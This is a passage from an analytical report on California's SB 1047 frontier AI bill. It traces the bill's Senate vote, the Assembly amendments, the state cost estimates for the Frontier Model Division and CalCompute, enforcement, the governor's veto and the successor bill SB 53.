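Caballero held SB 970 by not reading out its number, and this is the hardest result to explain. The staff described the bill as requiring the Judicial Council to review AI's impact on court proceedings and to develop rules for claims that AI had generated or altered evidence. On that description it looks cheaper than SB 1047. Its author was also a committee member, and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce had supported it on May 6, as it had SB 1047. The reason for holding it could have been its cost, its overlap with other bills,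 a drafting flaw or a policy disagreement.

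## The Senate floor and the fate of the costed provisions

SB 1047 left the Senate with every provision the Appropriations Committee had costed. By the end of August, the Assembly had removed the Frontier Model Division, its fees and the perjury clause, and had reduced CalCompute to a plan for a computing cluster. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### The Senate vote

The bill went from the committee to a final Senate vote in five days. On May 16, the Senate gave it a second reading and adopted the committee's amendment. By May 20 it was on the third reading file, the list of bills ready for debate and a vote.

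The Senate's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists SB 1047 as containing no appropriation. Passing the bill would have created the division without funding it, so the money would have had to come from a later budget.

The Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21 with 32 votes, 11 more than it needed. Thirty Democrats and two Republicans, Scott Wilk and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, voted for it, and Republican Shannon Grove cast the only vote against. Five Republicans (Jones, Seyarto, Brian Dahle, Janet Nguyen and Roger Niello) and two Democrats (Ben Allen and Marie Alvarado-Gil) did not vote. Jones and Seyarto had not voted in committee either.

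Allen was probably away. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024) shows no vote from him on several other bills that day, and he had supported SB 1047 in the Judiciary Committee. The other six voted on other bills that morning, so they probably chose not to vote on SB 1047.

The cost estimates do not seem to have changed anyone's vote. Concern about the cost is unlikely to explain why the six senators had no recorded vote on the floor, since all but Dahle had also had none on SB 1047 in a policy committee in April, before the fiscal analysis existed. Every senator who had voted for the bill in a policy committee, except Allen, voted for it again on the floor.

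Some senators objected to the cost of other bills that day. Seyarto opposed unemployment benefits for striking workers because the state's unemployment insurance debt was already $21 billion, and told colleagues that "we simply can't afford this". A senator making the same case against SB 1047 would have had to go back to the May 3 fiscal analysis for a figure.

### What the Assembly changed

The Assembly amended SB 1047 five times between June 5 and August 22. Its fiscal staff based their only dollar estimates on the July 3 version, which is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The table compares that version with the final bill.

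| Costed part | July 3 version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and the Government Operations Agency |
| Fees on developers | Enough to cover the division and the board | None |
| Civil enforcement | Attorney General, with the Labor Commissioner for some employment violations | Attorney General |
| Developers' certifications | Under penalty of perjury | Ordinary signed statements |
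| CalCompute | Department of Technology creates the cluster, if the budget provides money | A consortium plans the cluster, if the budget provides money |

### The division and its fees

In June, the Assembly privacy committee moved the division from the Department of Technology to a new Board of Frontier Models. The board would be within the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent agency, but independent of the department.

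Under the committee's changes, the division would also have to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, setting how much computing power made a model "covered". It could not change the requirement, by then in the bill, that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train.

The division kept its power to charge fees. The bill still limited those fees to the reasonable cost of administering the section that created the division, but that section now also created the board, so the fees could pay for more than before.

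On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with amendments that removed the division. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* reported that Wiener had accepted several changes in response to criticism, including some proposed by the AI company Anthropic. It also noted that dropping the division would probably make the bill cheaper. So the committee's approval does not show that it removed the division mainly to save money.

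When the Legislature removed the division from the bill, it also removed the fees and the special fund that would have held them. The final text gives no other state body the power to charge developers, so taxpayers would have had to pay for any remaining oversight.

Developers would still have had to pay private auditors. The July 3 version required annual independent audits from 2028, and the August amendments moved the start to 2026. The audit requirement would have shifted some of the cost of checking compliance from the state to the companies.

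Some of the division's work also moved to other state bodies. The Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds, written rules for audits and issued safety guidance, all subject to the board's approval. Developers would have sent their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General.

The bill also no longer required anyone to advise the Governor on AI emergencies, run a committee on open-source models or draft jury instructions. Instead of the instructions, it listed factors relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers.

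### The Assembly's estimate

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff reported in an August 7 analysis that the division and board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, an estimate from the Government Operations Agency. The committee removed the division a week later.

The $10 million excludes the cost of CalCompute. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $7.5 million on CalCompute in its first year, including $6 million on consultants. After that, it expected to spend $7.4 million a year: $3.7 million for 16 positions, $3 million for consultants and $700,000 for training state employees in generative AI. Together, the division, the board and CalCompute would have cost $12.4 million to $17.4 million a year, excluding enforcement and court costs.

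The Senate's figure of over $9 million a year covered both the division and the early work on CalCompute, so comparing it with the Assembly's $5 million to $10 million is misleading. The two estimates also came from different agencies. By July, the bill also called for annual regulations and support for a board, neither of which the Department of Technology had costed in May.

The Assembly's breakdown helps explain the Senate's figure. The department's 16 CalCompute positions cost about $231,000 each. At that rate, the 24 permanent positions in its May estimate would have cost about $5.55 million. Adding the same $3.7 million for consultants and training gives $9.25 million, which is consistent with "over $9 million". The setup costs were also similar, at over $7 million in May and $7.5 million in August, with two temporary positions in each estimate.

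The department had probably kept its CalCompute estimate and dropped the division's share. If so, the division accounted for only eight of the 24 positions in May and about $1.9 million of the yearly cost. CalCompute made up the other four-fifths of the yearly cost and nearly all the setup cost. Most of the spending the Senate committee considered would then have been for CalCompute, which could not start without a separate budget decision. The committee's amendment cut only the division's duties, so it could have saved no more than a fraction of the $1.9 million a year.

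The Government Operations Agency therefore expected the division and board to cost roughly three to five times what the Department of Technology had apparently allowed for the division alone. A five-member board could hardly account for the whole difference. The new regulations may have been expensive to write, or the department's May figure may have been too low.

Hiring was a problem for both agencies. The department told the Assembly's staff that private employers often paid generative AI specialists two or three times what the state did, and could also offer bonuses and stock. It warned that consultants might cost more than it had estimated if the state did not pay to train its own employees.

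The Assembly's staff included no cost for jailing perjurers, though the perjury clause was still in the bill. This suggests they did not expect enough convictions to matter. The August amendments then removed the clause, and with it any cost to county jails.

After those amendments, the Assembly's staff replaced their dollar figures with "unknown but potentially significant" costs for the board, the regulations and the Attorney General. Much the same had happened in the Senate after its committee amended the bill in May, though the Assembly's staff had a better reason because the bill had changed far more. Members of both houses voted on the floor without an official estimate of what the state's new oversight work would cost.

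### Enforcement

The August 7 analysis contains the only estimate of the Attorney General's costs. Staff wrote that enforcement might cost the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, "high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars annually".

The August amendments included changes that would lower this cost and others that would raise it. In the Senate's version, the Attorney General could seek a penalty based on a model's development cost whenever its developer committed a violation. In the final bill, the largest penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That would probably have meant fewer large cases, but the Attorney General's staff would also have had to handle the statements and reports that would have gone to the division before the amendments.

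The final bill could have recovered some of the money by directing penalties into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund and letting the Attorney General recover legal costs from defendants. This income would have been unpredictable. In a year when developers caused no harm, there might have been little or none, though the paperwork would have continued.

The courts' costs remained unknown. Their finances also appeared tighter than the Senate committee's staff had expected, because the final 2024–25 budget gave the Trial Court Trust Fund $37.3 million a year to make up for falling revenue, less than half of what the Governor had proposed.

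### CalCompute becomes a plan

CalCompute had support from both sides. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, praised the idea in the spring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the money would probably come from the large AI companies the bill would regulate. Those companies could then influence both the project and how the state regulated them.

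In June, Wiener agreed to work on placing CalCompute within California's university system. The final bill required a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. The university could accept donations if it hosted the cluster. The Department of Technology no longer had a role in creating it.

The consortium would only have planned the cluster. Its report was to cover who could use CalCompute, who would run it, what it would cost to build and maintain, and where the money might come from. The Department of Technology had never supplied a total cost, even in its August estimate.

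Asking for a plan was more sensible than asking for a cluster of unknown size, but the schedule was unrealistic. The report was due by January 1, 2026, and the consortium could not start until a budget act funded it. If the regular 2025–26 budget had done so, the consortium would have had at most six months to choose its members, study the state's computing needs and write the report.

### The veto and SB 53

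The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had already urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form, because they thought it created unnecessary risks for the state's economy.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He did not mention the bill's cost to the state.

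After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 was Wiener's next bill on the subject, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 brought back the plan for CalCompute and enforcement by the Attorney General, but not the Frontier Model Division, its fees, the board or the perjury clause. The perjury clause was the reason SB 1047 had been labeled a state-mandated local program. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an August staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, lists SB 53 as creating no such program.

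As in SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would house the work on CalCompute, and it could begin only after the Legislature appropriated the money. Newsom therefore signed CalCompute into state law without funding for even the plan.
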